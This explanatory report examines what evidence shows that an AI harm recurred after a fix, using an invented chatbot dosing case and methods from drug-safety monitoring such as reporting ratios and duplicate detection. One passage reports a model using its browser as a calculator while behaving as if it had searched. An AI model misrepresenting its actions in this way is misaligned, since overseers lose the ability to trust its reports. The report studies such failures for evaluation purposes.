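# What counts as sufficient evidence that an AI harm recurred

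## What does it mean for an AI harm to happen again?

An AI harm recurs when a system goes wrong in a way that someone has already tried to stop. People who keep records of such harms have no agreed test for deciding when this has happened. Public databases have recorded more than 9,000 incidents since 2016 in which an AI system directly or indirectly caused harm, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026). *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes whether to count repeats of one failure as one incident or many as an open problem. Anyone checking whether repairs to AI systems hold needs an answer, because they have to count the failures that came back. Drug regulators, car safety agencies and the people who catalogue software flaws faced versions of this problem long before AI developers did, and they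 have written rules for it.

### Five complaints about one chatbot

Take an invented case. In March a parent asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to give a three-year-old, and the chatbot gives an adult dose. The child falls ill and recovers. The developer adds an instruction that the model must never state a dose for a child and must refer the parent to a pharmacist. The instruction goes live on 1 April. In early July five complaints reach the developer, all about dangerous dosing advice. At least four stories fit:

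- One child received an adult dose in June, and five people wrote in about it: both parents, a pharmacist, a hospital doctor and a journalist.
- Five families, in five separate conversations in June, each got an adult dose for a small child.
- Five adults with kidney disease got the standard dose, which was too high for them. An instruction about children could not have prevented that.
- All five conversations took place in March, and the families took three months to complain.

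The harm recurred once if all the letters are about the same child, and five times if they are about five families. It did not recur if the letters are about kidney patients or date back to March. A real batch of complaints could easily include a mix of these four cases.

An *event* is one occurrence of harm or near harm, however many people describe it. A *report* is one document or submission about an event, and a *duplicate* is a second report of an event already on record. A *failure mode* is a way in which a system goes wrong, and can be defined by its cause, its visible result or both. A *fix* is any change meant to stop a failure mode, such as retraining, a new instruction, a filter or a software update. A *recurrence* is a new event with the same failure mode that occurs after the fix took effect. *Exposure* is the amount of use in which the harm could have occurred, which here means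 conversations about children's doses, not all conversations.

Whoever sorts the complaints also needs a *matching rule*, meaning stated criteria for treating two reports as one event, or two events as one failure mode. A *false match* joins two unrelated items, while a *missed match* leaves two items separate that belong together.

### Four questions, in order

The first step is to check whether any two reports describe the same event. The best evidence is an identifier for the conversation itself, but the date of the conversation, the child's age, the drug and the town also help. Press coverage rarely includes that much detail. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor builds its entries from clusters of news articles and processes them in a four-day window, yet follow-up articles can appear months or years after an event. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*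 (2026) points out that a single incident can therefore end up as several entries. Allmendinger and colleagues avoid one form of this duplication by counting a harmful event and any later lawsuit or investigation as one incident. Under that rule, a lawsuit filed in July over the March overdose is another report of the same incident.

Once the events are separated, the analyst has to decide whether two of them share a failure mode, which requires the text of the conversations, the system's settings at the time and some account of the cause. Analysts can defensibly draw the line in different places. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) need a definition of "new" because they want to estimate how likely a system is to fail in a way its testers have not yet seen. They suggest using a fixed list of categories,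 a measure of similarity between outputs, or the mitigations already in place, in which case a failure is new if those mitigations would not address it. That last criterion suits testers but works badly for judging repairs, because any failure that a weak fix did not prevent would count as new, and never as evidence that the fix had failed. For recurrence, it seems better to ask whether the developer *meant* the fix to stop events like the later one.

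In January 2026, Google removed the AI-written summaries above its search results for two questions about the normal range of liver blood tests, after the Guardian reported misleading health advice in such summaries. Slightly different searches, such as "lft reference range", still produced summaries, according to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*. The British Liver Trust (2026), a patient charity, welcomed the change but warned that a differently worded question might still bring up a misleading summary. The reworded searches show the same failure if it is defined by its visible result, but a new one if it is defined by the exact query that Google acted on. Google partly disputes that the summaries were misleading, saying that its clinicians had found the information "not inaccurate" in many instances.

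Whether a harm recurred after a fix also depends on when the system produced the answer, not when the complaint arrived, and on when the fix reached that user's version, not when the developer announced it. A parent who saved the March answer and followed it in June suffered a harm after the fix, but the fix could not have prevented it. Establishing these dates requires logs with times and version numbers, plus a record of the roll-out. Sidhu and colleagues write that an investigation needs information of both kinds, on how users interacted with the system and on what its operators modified after release.

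A claim that a harm has not recurred also needs dates. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) tracked 118 failures by AI coding agents in one personal collection of files, and marked a failure as not recurring only if at least seven days had passed since its fix. Even by that modest standard, 39 failures recurred, 8 did not and 71 were unknown, 53 of them because seven days had not yet passed. The recurrence rate could therefore be anywhere from 33%, if none of the unknown failures recurred, to 93%, if all of them did. One user's files are limited evidence about AI systems in general, but the example shows how much uncertainty can be hidden by requiring a yes or no answer for every failure.

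The last question is whether the rate of harm changed, which depends on the number of conversations as well as the number of recurrences. Suppose that all five July complaints are true recurrences and that the developer's logs contain no others. Suppose also that the logs from before the fix show 10 bad answers in 200,000 conversations about children's doses, or 5 per 100,000. If parents had 500,000 such conversations after the fix, the rate fell by four fifths, to 1 per 100,000, though five children still got the wrong dose. If they had only 50,000, the rate doubled to 10 per 100,000.

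So a claim about the rate needs counts and exposure from both periods, and people must have looked equally hard in both. Looking harder can raise the count even if the rate hasn't changed. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's ledger, 35 of the 48 cases of out-of-date documentation came from audits on a single day. In the chatbot case, press coverage of the March overdose could teach parents to recognise a bad dose and report it, and complaints would rise even if bad answers became rarer.

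### Why a repaired model is harder to judge than a replaced part

A developer who changes a chatbot's instructions can't inspect the fix the way a mechanic can inspect a new brake hose. A language model normally picks each piece of its answer partly by chance, so the same question can get a sound answer once and a dangerous one the next time.

Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026), in *User Beware*, measured this for dosing advice. In mid-2025, six investigators put three cases of patients with failing kidneys to six freely available chatbots. Each investigator also gave every case to one of the chatbots three times, each time in a new browser session. Between repeats, the recommended daily dose varied by 0 to 1000% of the lowest figure. The average variation was 50% for OpenEvidence, which is built for clinicians, and 469% for ChatGPT. The cases were difficult and the chatbots are now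 more than a year old, so the figures are no guide to current products.

A model's response to the same harmful request can also vary. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of words is. The verdict (refused, partly answered or answered) changed across combinations for between 18% and 28% of the requests, depending on the model. Some of that variation is noise from the AI judge that assigned the verdicts.

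By contrast, *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, a study of elderly patients, found that answers were highly reproducible across two points in time. *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* reports an intermediate result. Researchers asked three chatbots about diabetes medicines and repeated the questions two weeks later. Accuracy scores matched exactly in 67.4% of cases and safety scores in 83.3%. A developer who had released a fix between the two dates could have mistaken the differences for its effect.

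One good answer after 1 April therefore does not show that the chatbot was fixed. If the invented chatbot still gave an adult dose once in 50 tries, a tester would see nothing wrong 94% of the time after asking three times, and 36% of the time after asking 50 times. One bad answer also does not show that the fix had no effect, because the chatbot may have given an adult dose once in five tries before the fix.

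Even a real improvement may not be due to the fix. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five old failures on a newer model, with and without their fixes, three times each. The agent finished four of the tasks, and in three of those the failure did not recur even without the fix. The newer model may have been better, or the replay may have missed whatever triggered the original failure. The experiment could not show which, and three runs are too few to show that a failure is gone. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of an AI agent in daily operation, describes the reverse case, in which a sound repair to file ownership was unrelated to the error it targeted. The mistake was discovered only because the measured number did not change.

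The system also keeps changing for other reasons. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour across about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI. For the median category, the rate varied more during the life of one model than between that model and its successor. Updates to the models' standing instructions complicate this comparison, but they would equally complicate a comparison of rates before and after 1 April.

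### Possible, repeated, or no rarer

People who argue about a failed fix often treat three claims as one, though each needs its own evidence: that the failure is still possible, that the harm occurred again, and that the fix did not reduce the rate of harm.

The medical case report *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows why evidence that an AI could cause harm doesn't establish that it did. A 60-year-old man replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT, and he arrived in hospital with bromide poisoning. His doctors could not obtain the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and no specific health warning. This established that the chatbot could give such an answer, but the doctors concede that nobody will ever know for certain what answer their patient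 read. Similarly, the reworded liver searches show that Google's fix was incomplete, but neither The Independent nor the charity describes a patient who was harmed as a result.

The rate of a harm is hard to establish, and a test before release can badly misestimate it. Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, seemingly mainly because the simulated setting did not match the real one. Tests may also miss rare failures entirely, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

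In the invented case, a tester who coaxes an adult dose out of the chatbot in July shows that the failure is possible. A June log in which a parent received that dose and gave it to a child shows that the harm recurred. Neither shows how often the failure happens. If the developer proves that the failure rate fell by four fifths, that does not refute the family's claim that the harm recurred.

### Borrowed rules and interested parties

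Drug safety and software security are useful comparisons because both have written rules for repeated reports and for remedies that only partly work. A patient and a doctor may each report the same reaction, and a drug with a new warning on its label can still cause that reaction, but less often. A software patch can close one way into a program and leave another open. *X.js* (2026), a benchmark of security flaws in JavaScript packages, counts a recurrence when a new advisory concerns the same package and the same class of weakness as an earlier one and affects a version released after the patch. It cautions that the two advisories may concern different code. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that EU rules for financial firms put more emphasis on cause, adding together related computer incidents that share a root cause.

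*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a redesign of the AI Incident Database that drew on CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The redesign gave closely similar repeats their own category, the "variant". However, McGregor (2026) argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that security methods cause friction when people force them onto incidents unrelated to security.

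The choice of standard favors some parties over others, and people can prefer the one that favors them without acting in bad faith. A strict standard requires strong proof that a harm recurred, which helps a developer defend a repair. Developers also have legal reasons for caution, because a company that records the harms its AI has caused may have to hand that record to the other side in a lawsuit. McGregor thinks this is why the firms best placed to understand failures are reluctant to document them. An engineer who knows that the kidney cases and the child cases have different causes is also right to keep them apart. A loose standard helps critics and injured users, who have a fair point as well, since a family has little reason to care which instruction failed. Regulators may want a loose standard for early warning and a strict one before they order a company to act. For researchers,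 a loose standard yields more cases to study, but less clean ones.

A loose matching rule can favor a developer on one question and a critic on another. A developer who too readily treats five letters about five children as one event leaves four recurrences out of the count, while a critic who too readily treats the kidney cases as the old failure adds five. Calling a standard loose or strict therefore means little unless one says which of the four questions it applies to.

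## When do drug-safety monitors treat reports as a pattern?

A regulator can't conclude much from twelve reports of seizures in people taking a certain drug. If a million people took the drug, some of them would have had seizures anyway, and nobody reports the patients who stayed well. Drug regulators therefore first check whether the event appears more often in reports about this drug than in reports about other drugs. If it does, someone investigates.

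Doctors, pharmacists, patients and drug companies send in reports when they suspect that a medicine did harm, a system called *spontaneous reporting*. The US Food and Drug Administration has more than 32 million of these reports, according to *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (Lakhan, 2026). The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which oversees drug safety across the European Union, runs a similar database called EudraVigilance. These databases don't record how many people take each drug, and regulators often have no reliable figure for this, so they often can't work out what share of those people had a reaction.

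### Twelve reports in a thousand

Suppose a database has 1,000 reports about an invented drug, and 12 of them mention seizures. It also has 100,000 reports about all other drugs, of which 200 mention seizures. Analysts set this out in a two-by-two table:

| | Mention seizures | Don't mention seizures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 12 | 988 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

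The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) is the share of the drug's reports that mention the event, divided by the same share for other drugs. Here it is 1.2% divided by 0.2%, or 6. The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) divides odds instead of shares. The odds are 12 to 988 for the drug and 200 to 99,800 for the other drugs, so the ROR is 6.06. The two measures are close when the event makes up a small share of the reports.

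With only 12 reports, chance could have moved the ratio a lot, so analysts add a 95% confidence interval. *An in-depth exploration of the association between olanzapine, quetiapine and acute pancreatitis* gives the usual formula. The standard error of the PRR's natural logarithm is the square root of (1/12 − 1/1,000 + 1/200 − 1/100,000), or about 0.296. Multiplying that by 1.96 and taking the exponential gives about 1.78. The interval runs from 6 ÷ 1.78 to 6 × 1.78, or about 3.4 to 10.7.

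The European Medicines Agency's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) tested a rule that requires at least three reports naming both the drug and the event, and a lower bound above 1 for the PRR's interval. The invented drug easily meets both conditions. The result is a *signal of disproportionate reporting*, meaning that the drug and the event appear together more often than a preset threshold allows.

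Other researchers use stricter rules. *Sex- and age-stratified pharmacovigilance of methotrexate-associated adverse events in pediatric leukemia* also requires a PRR of at least 2 and a minimum score on a chi-squared test. Suppose 20 of a second drug's 6,000 reports mention seizures. Its PRR is 1.67 and its interval starts at 1.05, so it raises an alert under the first rule but not under the stricter one.

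The result also depends on how finely the database sorts events. If staff file the 12 seizure reports under four different terms, three to each, no term reaches a minimum of five reports. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) treats two terms as effectively synonymous if a person reporting on a single patient, without a specialist's evaluation, would not necessarily know which one to use.

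### What a threshold costs

With a low threshold, reviewers get more alerts than they can handle, many of them false, and have less time for the real ones. They discover reactions late or not at all if the threshold is high. According to the European Medicines Agency, the choice of threshold affects performance much more than the choice between measures such as the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) and the reporting odds ratio (ROR).

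To reduce false alarms, the agency prefers to raise the minimum number of reports rather than the minimum ratio. Drugs that greatly increase a risk tend to have high reporting ratios, so a higher minimum ratio screens out drugs that increase a risk only modestly. A modest increase can still hurt many people if many people take the drug.

A 2013 test on EudraVigilance data supports this preference. Researchers tried a range of thresholds on known adverse reactions, varying both the lower bound of the PRR and the number of reports. For each setting, they counted the reactions caught, how much earlier these could have been investigated, and the false positives. Raising the PRR threshold reduced false positives but missed many more reactions. Raising the minimum from three reports to five cut false positives by 25% and lost 12% of the true signals that would otherwise have been detected early.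 The researchers suggested making this second change first for drugs with a well-established safety profile.

The EMA's later practice is similar. *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting of Non‑Serious Safety Reports to EudraVigilance* (Candore, Monzon and colleagues, 2021) describes a minimum of five reports for most drugs and three for those on the additional monitoring list, which regulators watch especially closely. The agency calculates the ROR separately in five regions of the world. It raises an alert if the lower bound is above 1 in at least one region and the event is on a list of medically important events.

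The European Medicines Agency study was a retrospective test of such screening on 405 important reactions that regulators had added to product information between 2003 and 2007. The three-report rule would have flagged 217 of them (54%) earlier than the usual methods did, by an average of almost two and a half years. It would have flagged 79 later and missed 109. Reviewers would have had to assess about seven alerts for each reaction caught early, which seems a reasonable amount of work for that much warning.

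Candore and colleagues report that the newer rule flagged a much lower share of known reactions, about 11%. About one alert in seven matched a known reaction. Their list of known reactions was much broader, though, and 81% of the reactions on it had never appeared in a spontaneous report to EudraVigilance, so no threshold could have found them. Some of the apparent false alarms may also be real reactions that nobody has confirmed yet.

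The same study shows that a database can produce more alerts just by growing. From late 2017, EU law required companies and national authorities to submit non-serious reports as well as serious ones. Including the non-serious reports raised the number of alerts by 5.5%. Candore and colleagues then shuffled the new reports, so that each drug and each event appeared as often as before but in random combinations. The number of alerts still rose by 4.4%, so most of the increase could have come from volume alone.

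The 2017 guidance still appears to be current, although a revision is due because a 2025 EU regulation changed companies' duties to monitor EudraVigilance. In January 2026, the European Medicines Agency's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2026) scheduled the update of Module IX, the chapter to which the guidance belongs, for the second quarter of that year. In August, the agency's guidance list, *Good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)*, still described the updates for that regulation as upcoming.

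### From a signal to a cause

A statistical signal is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't by itself show that the medicine caused the event. The patient's illness or another medicine may be responsible, as the European Medicines Agency's *Signal management* explains. According to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, the PRR, like all disproportionality measures, does not measure risk, so a PRR of 6 does not mean that people who take the drug are six times as likely to have a seizure.

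The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which manages the World Health Organization's global database of drug reactions, reviews reports in three steps, according to *Paediatric safety signals identified in VigiBase*. A computer first screens the reports. Staff then check whether the product information already describes the reaction, and drop cases with another obvious explanation or too little information. Finally, scientists and clinicians assess the individual reports and read the literature. Many alerts fail the early checks. In a pilot study mentioned in *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making*, reviewers examined about 500 statistical signals from British primary care records, rather than from spontaneous reports, and closed more than 400 at the validation stage.

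Under the European Medicines Agency's *Explanatory Note to GVP Module VII* (2026), a company investigating a signal can conclude that the evidence refutes it, that the reaction is an *identified risk*, where there is sufficient evidence that the drug caused it, or that the reaction is a *potential risk*, where there is reason to suspect the drug but not enough to conclude that it is the cause. If the evidence supports none of these conclusions, the signal stays open.

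Some of the best evidence about whether a drug caused an individual patient's reaction comes from stopping the drug (*dechallenge*) and starting it again (*rechallenge*). If the reaction fades after the first step and returns after the second, coincidence is a much less likely explanation. Doctors rarely restart a drug on purpose after a dangerous reaction, so many rechallenges happen by accident, for example when a second doctor prescribes the same drug without knowing the patient's history.

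The World Health Organization and the Uppsala centre have a standard scale for grading individual cases, known as the WHO-UMC system:

- **Certain:** the timing is plausible, neither disease nor other drugs can explain the event, and the patient's response to stopping the drug fits. The event must also be a specific, recognisable one, and a rechallenge must be satisfactory if the assessor considers one necessary.
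- **Probable:** the timing is reasonable, another cause is unlikely and the response to stopping is clinically reasonable. This grade does not require rechallenge.
- **Possible:** the timing is reasonable, but disease or other drugs could also explain the event.
- **Unlikely:** the timing makes a link improbable, and other explanations are plausible.

Two further grades cover cases that need more data and cases that nobody can assess, because the information is missing or contradictory.

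A positive rechallenge, in which a reaction returns when the patient takes the drug again, is the closest drug safety comes to proof of recurrence in one person. But it doesn't test whether a fix worked, because normally nothing has changed between the two doses. Suppose a patient has a seizure on 20 milligrams, the doctor halves the dose to prevent another, and the patient has a second seizure on 10 milligrams. This is much more like a harm that recurs after a fix. The second seizure suggests that the lower dose did not protect this patient, but one case isn't enough to tell whether lower doses reduce seizures in general.

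### When a known reaction returns

Now suppose regulators confirm that the invented drug causes seizures, and add a warning that people with epilepsy should not take it. Ordinary screening is poorly suited to finding out whether the seizures come back. The European Medicines Agency notes that most routine methods look for unknown links between drugs and events, and assume that those links stay constant over time. At the Uppsala centre's second step, a reviewer checks whether the reaction is already known, and may have no reason to take a listed one further.

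Screening usually uses all the reports received so far, which makes a change hard to see. In the table below, seizure reports fall to the background level in the first year after the warning and return to their old level in the second. The share for other drugs stays at 0.2% throughout.

| Period | Reports about the drug | Mention seizures | PRR for the period | PRR for all reports so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
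| Before the warning | 1,000 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| First year after | 1,000 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Second year after | 1,000 | 12 | 6 | 4.3 |

In the first year, the cumulative ratio would still raise an alert, even though the excess has disappeared. In the second, the problem returns completely, but the cumulative ratio rises only from 3.5 to 4.3. An analyst who calculated the ratio for each year separately would see it rise from 1 to 6.

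*An algorithm to detect unexpected increases in frequency of reports* (Pinheiro, Candore and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool that European Medicines Agency staff built to forecast the next month's number of reports about a drug and an event from the previous six months of reports. The tool raises an alert when the actual number exceeds both the upper limit of the forecast and a minimum of three or five reports. If at least four of the previous six months had no reports, it skips the forecast and applies only the minimum.

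They tried it on 13 past problems and found eight of them, including all five manufacturing defects and two of the three cases of drug abuse, but only one of the five medication errors. One of the defects, the contamination of the blood thinner heparin in 2008, caused a wave of allergic reactions that people did not at first connect with a fault in the product. A familiar reaction can recur for a new reason. A count of allergic reactions shows that something has changed, but a chemist has to determine whether the old failure has returned or a new one is causing the same symptoms.

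But the tool raised a very large number of false alarms. Even at the best setting, only 1.29% of alerts, or about one in 78, corresponded to one of the known problems. Pinheiro and colleagues also used a generous time window, counting an alert as correct if it came anywhere from a year before regulators logged the problem to six months after. The tool might help a large agency decide where to look, but an alert from it is very weak evidence that a harm has returned.

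Monitors must also decide when to reopen a closed signal, which they call *re-signalling*. Without a rule, the computer can flag the same pair every month because the old reports are still in the database. Monitors could wait for a certain number of new reports, but a drug that attracts 2,500 reports a year will collect about five that mention seizures from the background alone. Waiting for the cumulative ratio to rise is slow, for the reason the table shows. Testing only the reports that arrived after closure avoids both problems, but the interval is wider because there are fewer reports.

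How often monitors check also affects the risk of a false alert. Suppose each batch of new reports has a 2.5% chance of producing one. A harmless drug would have about a 10% chance of at least one false alert in a year of quarterly checks, and about a 26% chance in a year of monthly checks. More frequent checks find a real problem sooner, but a monitor who checks every month needs a stricter rule to keep false alerts as rare as they would be with quarterly checks.

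If a company has followed up a signal and the evidence is still inconclusive, the European Medicines Agency decides case by case whether the work should continue. It considers the medical importance of the reaction, the number of people exposed, the likely effect on the balance of benefits and risks, and the overall weight of the evidence. Martínez-Cadena and Garza-Villafuerte (2026), in *Quarterly persistence as a signal prioritization framework in FAERS*, propose giving priority to signals that persist from one quarter to the next. That could help to sort a long list, but it might give low priority to a harm that stopped after a warning and later returned, because there would be a gap between the alerts.

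### Did the warning work?

A drop in reports after a warning is not enough to show that the warning worked, because reports may already have been falling. For example, reports of seizures might fall by one a month for two years, from 30 to 19 in the year before the warning and from 18 to 7 in the year after it. The monthly average would fall from 24.5 to 12.5. Comparing only those averages would suggest that the warning had roughly halved reports, even though they fell at the same rate before and after it.

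An *interrupted time series* deals with this by estimating the earlier trend and checking whether the numbers departed from it after the change, either by jumping at once (a step) or by starting to rise or fall at a different pace (a slope). *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?* (Segec, Slattery and colleagues, 2020) used this method on 11 substances that regulators had added to the additional monitoring list, which is meant to encourage reporting. The study compared monthly reports for the 12 months before and after. No substance showed a significant immediate jump, the effect the researchers had planned to test for, but they did find a significant gradual increase, which a test for a jump alone would have missed.

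The aim in that study was to increase reports. If a warning is supposed to prevent harm, an increase in reports is ambiguous. Doctors may have ignored the warning, or they may have read it and begun to recognise and report a reaction they used to overlook. To tell which happened, an evaluator would want evidence that doesn't depend on people choosing to write to a regulator, such as whether doctors stopped prescribing the drug to people with epilepsy and whether hospital records show fewer seizures among people who take it.

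Drug-safety staff use the term *stimulated reporting* when publicity, a warning or a campaign prompts people to report. The European Medicines Agency lists other reasons why reports may increase without any new danger, including rapid sales growth, seasonal use of a vaccine and duplicate reports. It considers changes in the ratio less vulnerable than changes in the raw count to factors that affect the whole product, such as general publicity.

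The invented drug shows why that protection is limited. If news about the drug doubles every kind of report, 24 out of 2,000 reports mention seizures and the PRR is still 6. If the news is about seizures and brings in 12 extra reports that all mention them, 24 out of 1,012 reports mention seizures and the PRR rises to almost 12. A safety warning names a specific reaction, so it is likely to have the second effect. The ratio is least reliable just after a fix, when people most want to know whether the fix worked.

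### Applying the methods to AI

The invented chatbot that gave a child an adult dose raises the same problems, but its developer has better data than a drug regulator. Regulators use the PRR largely because they don't know how many people took the drug. The developer can use its logs to count the conversations about children's doses and find how many contained a bad answer. It should calculate that rate instead of a PRR, and use complaints to learn what isn't in the logs, such as whether a child fell ill.

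Rechallenge also works better on software. The developer can replay the March conversation on the repaired chatbot thousands of times without hurting anyone, and replay it on the old version for comparison. This requires the original conversation and a saved copy of the old version. The doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning had neither, so their test was a bit like giving a similar drug to a different patient. Even if an exact replay reproduces the failure, it shows only that the failure is still possible.

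People outside the company have a harder task, because the usefulness of a PRR depends on the reports used for comparison. The European Medicines Agency assumes that reports about other drugs cover a diverse mix of products, most of which have no link to the event. An equivalent for AI is hard to find. If the comparison group consists of self-driving cars and image generators, which don't give medical advice, almost any chatbot that answers health questions will seem unusually prone to dosing errors. If it consists of chatbots built on the same underlying model, they may all have the same fault. If 1,200 of their 100,000 complaints concerned bad doses, a chatbot with 12 such complaints in 1,000 would have a PRR of exactly 1, which would not reveal the fault.

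Public AI databases are also small. If the roughly 9,000 incidents on record were spread evenly over 100 systems and 50 types of failure, each combination would have fewer than two, below even the lower minimum of three. Some databases also draw on news coverage, so the background depends on what journalists find interesting. A ratio from such data could suggest where to look, but it would be weak evidence that a failure had recurred.

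Trend tests need a stable product. The method of Pinheiro and colleagues bases its forecast on six months of earlier reports. A chatbot may be updated several times in that period, so the forecast would mix the behaviour of different versions. A developer could group complaints by version instead of by month, as long as it records which version each user had.

The European Medicines Agency keeps a list of *designated medical events*, which are serious and often caused by medicines, and reviewers look at reports of these events regardless of the statistics. An AI developer could do the same for a short list of severe harms. A single report of a child's overdose would then go straight to a person who can retrieve the conversation and check whether it took place after the fix.

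## How do drug-safety monitors tell a repeat from a duplicate report?

The 12 seizure reports about the invented drug suggest a pattern only if they describe different patients. Suppose a woman has a seizure, and both she and her doctor report it to the regulator. She also tells the manufacturer, which must forward her report. Her doctor later sends test results, and a clerk files them under a new case number instead of adding them to the first report. The database now has four reports of one seizure. If the doctor publishes the case in a journal, every company that sells the drug may submit it again.

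*An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics* (Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes these routes and one more. A company that monitors the European database may find another company's report there and have to send it to the FDA, which may already have it.

Drug-safety monitors count reports as duplicates if they describe the same event, in the same patient, after the same product, on the same occasion. If a woman has a seizure after taking a drug, then takes it again and has another, the second seizure is a new event, known as a positive rechallenge. But the reports of her two seizures would agree on her age, sex, country, drug and reaction, and might differ only in their dates.

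### Twelve reports, four patients

Suppose a reviewer reads the 12 seizure reports and finds that they describe only four patients. Removing the eight extra reports leaves 992 reports about the drug, four of which mention seizures. The PRR falls from 6 to about 2.

| What the 12 reports describe | Reports left that mention seizures | All reports left about the drug | PRR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
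| 12 patients | 12 | 1,000 | 6.0 | 3.4 to 10.7 |
| 5 patients | 5 | 993 | 2.5 | 1.04 to 6.1 |
| 4 patients | 4 | 992 | 2.0 | 0.75 to 5.4 |

The signal barely holds with five patients and disappears with four, because the interval then includes 1. If the reviewer can't tell whether two of the reports are about the same patient, how they count them could decide whether anyone investigates.

These figures assume that the reports about other drugs contain no duplicates, which is unlikely. If people reported every seizure three times, whatever the drug, the 200 seizure reports about other drugs would describe about 67 patients. Removing the duplicates from both groups of reports would bring the PRR back to 6, with a wider interval of 2.2 to 16.5. Removing them only from the reports about the suspected drug can therefore make a dangerous drug look safe.

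Duplicates can hide a signal too. If five of the drug's 1,000 reports mention seizures and all five are real, the PRR is 2.5 and its lower bound is just above 1. Adding 100 duplicate seizure reports about other drugs lowers the PRR to 1.7 and its lower bound to 0.69. Janiczak and colleagues consider this the more insidious kind of error, presumably because nobody investigates a missing alert.

A late duplicate can also look like a recurrence. In the earlier example, seizure reports about the drug fell to two in the first year after the warning and rose to 12 in the second. If companies filed 10 of those 12 reports from one article about a patient who had a seizure before the warning, only two seizures took place in the second year and the PRR is still about 1. Counting by the date of the seizure instead of the date of the report would prevent this mistake, if the reports give the seizure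 date.

### How much duplicates differ

The FDA team took 2,297 reports from 12 safety reviews the agency completed in 2020. Two reviewers judged each report, and another person settled their disagreements. They classified 901 reports (39%) as duplicates, in 237 sets. Half the sets had two reports, and the largest had 21. Each set describes one event, so the reports describe 1,633 events in total, and 664 of the reports (29%) were surplus.

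The sample was not random, and the team expects focused reviews to contain more duplicates than the whole database. The share of duplicates also varied widely between reviews. One had no duplicates among 101 reports, while another, of an anti-infective drug, had 51 among 54. A monitor therefore can't correct for duplicates by subtracting a standard percentage. Serious outcomes were more common among the duplicates (97%, against 83% of the other reports), so serious events may be overcounted more than others.

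One might expect two reports of the same event to match, but they usually didn't. The team checked whether all the reports in a set agreed on seven details, and read the narratives to fill in missing ages and sexes:

| Detail | Sets in which all reports agreed |
|---|---|
| Country | 97% |
| Patient's sex | 94% |
| Patient's age | 89% |
| Suspected products | 70% |
| Other products taken | 62% |
| Whether the outcome was serious | 60% |
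| Terms used for the event | 29% |
| All seven | 16% |

The terms for the event probably differ so often because different people choose them. Manufacturers code most reports, and FDA staff code those sent directly to the agency. A rule that required exact agreement on all seven details would have fully matched only 39 of the 237 sets.

Researchers often use even simpler rules. *Disproportionality analysis of adverse event reporting with aspirin, statins, and their co-exposure* describes the common procedure of keeping only the latest report under each case number. This removes old versions of a report, but not duplicates filed under a different case number.

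Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026), in *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, counted reports as duplicates if they matched on nine fields, allowing a small difference in one of three of those fields. Removing the matches cut the FDA's database from 26.3 million reports to 20.3 million. They acknowledge that such a method can miss duplicates and discard genuine reports, and both seem likely here. Most true duplicates in the FDA sample differed by more than a typing error, so the rule would miss many of them. The rule also treats a field that is empty in both reports as a match, and only 54% of the FDA's reports give the patient's sex, so two reports with little information could match by default.

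### When the events really are alike

Janiczak and colleagues also compared the narratives, the free-text accounts of what happened. They used a language model to turn each narrative into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. A score near 1 means two narratives are very close in meaning. The median score was 0.87 for pairs of duplicates and 0.48 for randomly chosen pairs of non-duplicates.

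With a cutoff of 0.72, the method had a *sensitivity* of 96%, meaning it caught 96% of the duplicate pairs, and a *specificity* of 94%, meaning it correctly left 94% of the random pairs apart. But the test was easy, because the random pairs came from 12 reviews of different drugs and reactions. A typical pair might combine a report of a heart problem after a cancer drug with a report of a birth defect after a neurological drug.

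The team then compared reports from within the same review, which mostly concern the same drug and reaction. The median score for duplicates was still 0.87, but the median for non-duplicates rose to 0.67. At a stricter cutoff of 0.76, the method caught 92% of duplicates but wrongly matched 30% of non-duplicate pairs, up from 6% in the earlier comparison.

Wrongly flagging 30% of non-duplicate pairs is a bigger problem in practice than the percentage suggests, because most pairs of reports are not duplicates. A review with 100 reports has 4,950 possible pairs. If 20 of them are duplicates, the method would catch about 18 and flag about 1,480 pairs of different patients, so only about one flagged pair in 80 would be right. Noren, Meldau and Ellenius (2025) warn in *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition* that testing a detector of rare items on data with an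 unrealistically large share of positives makes the detector look better than it is.

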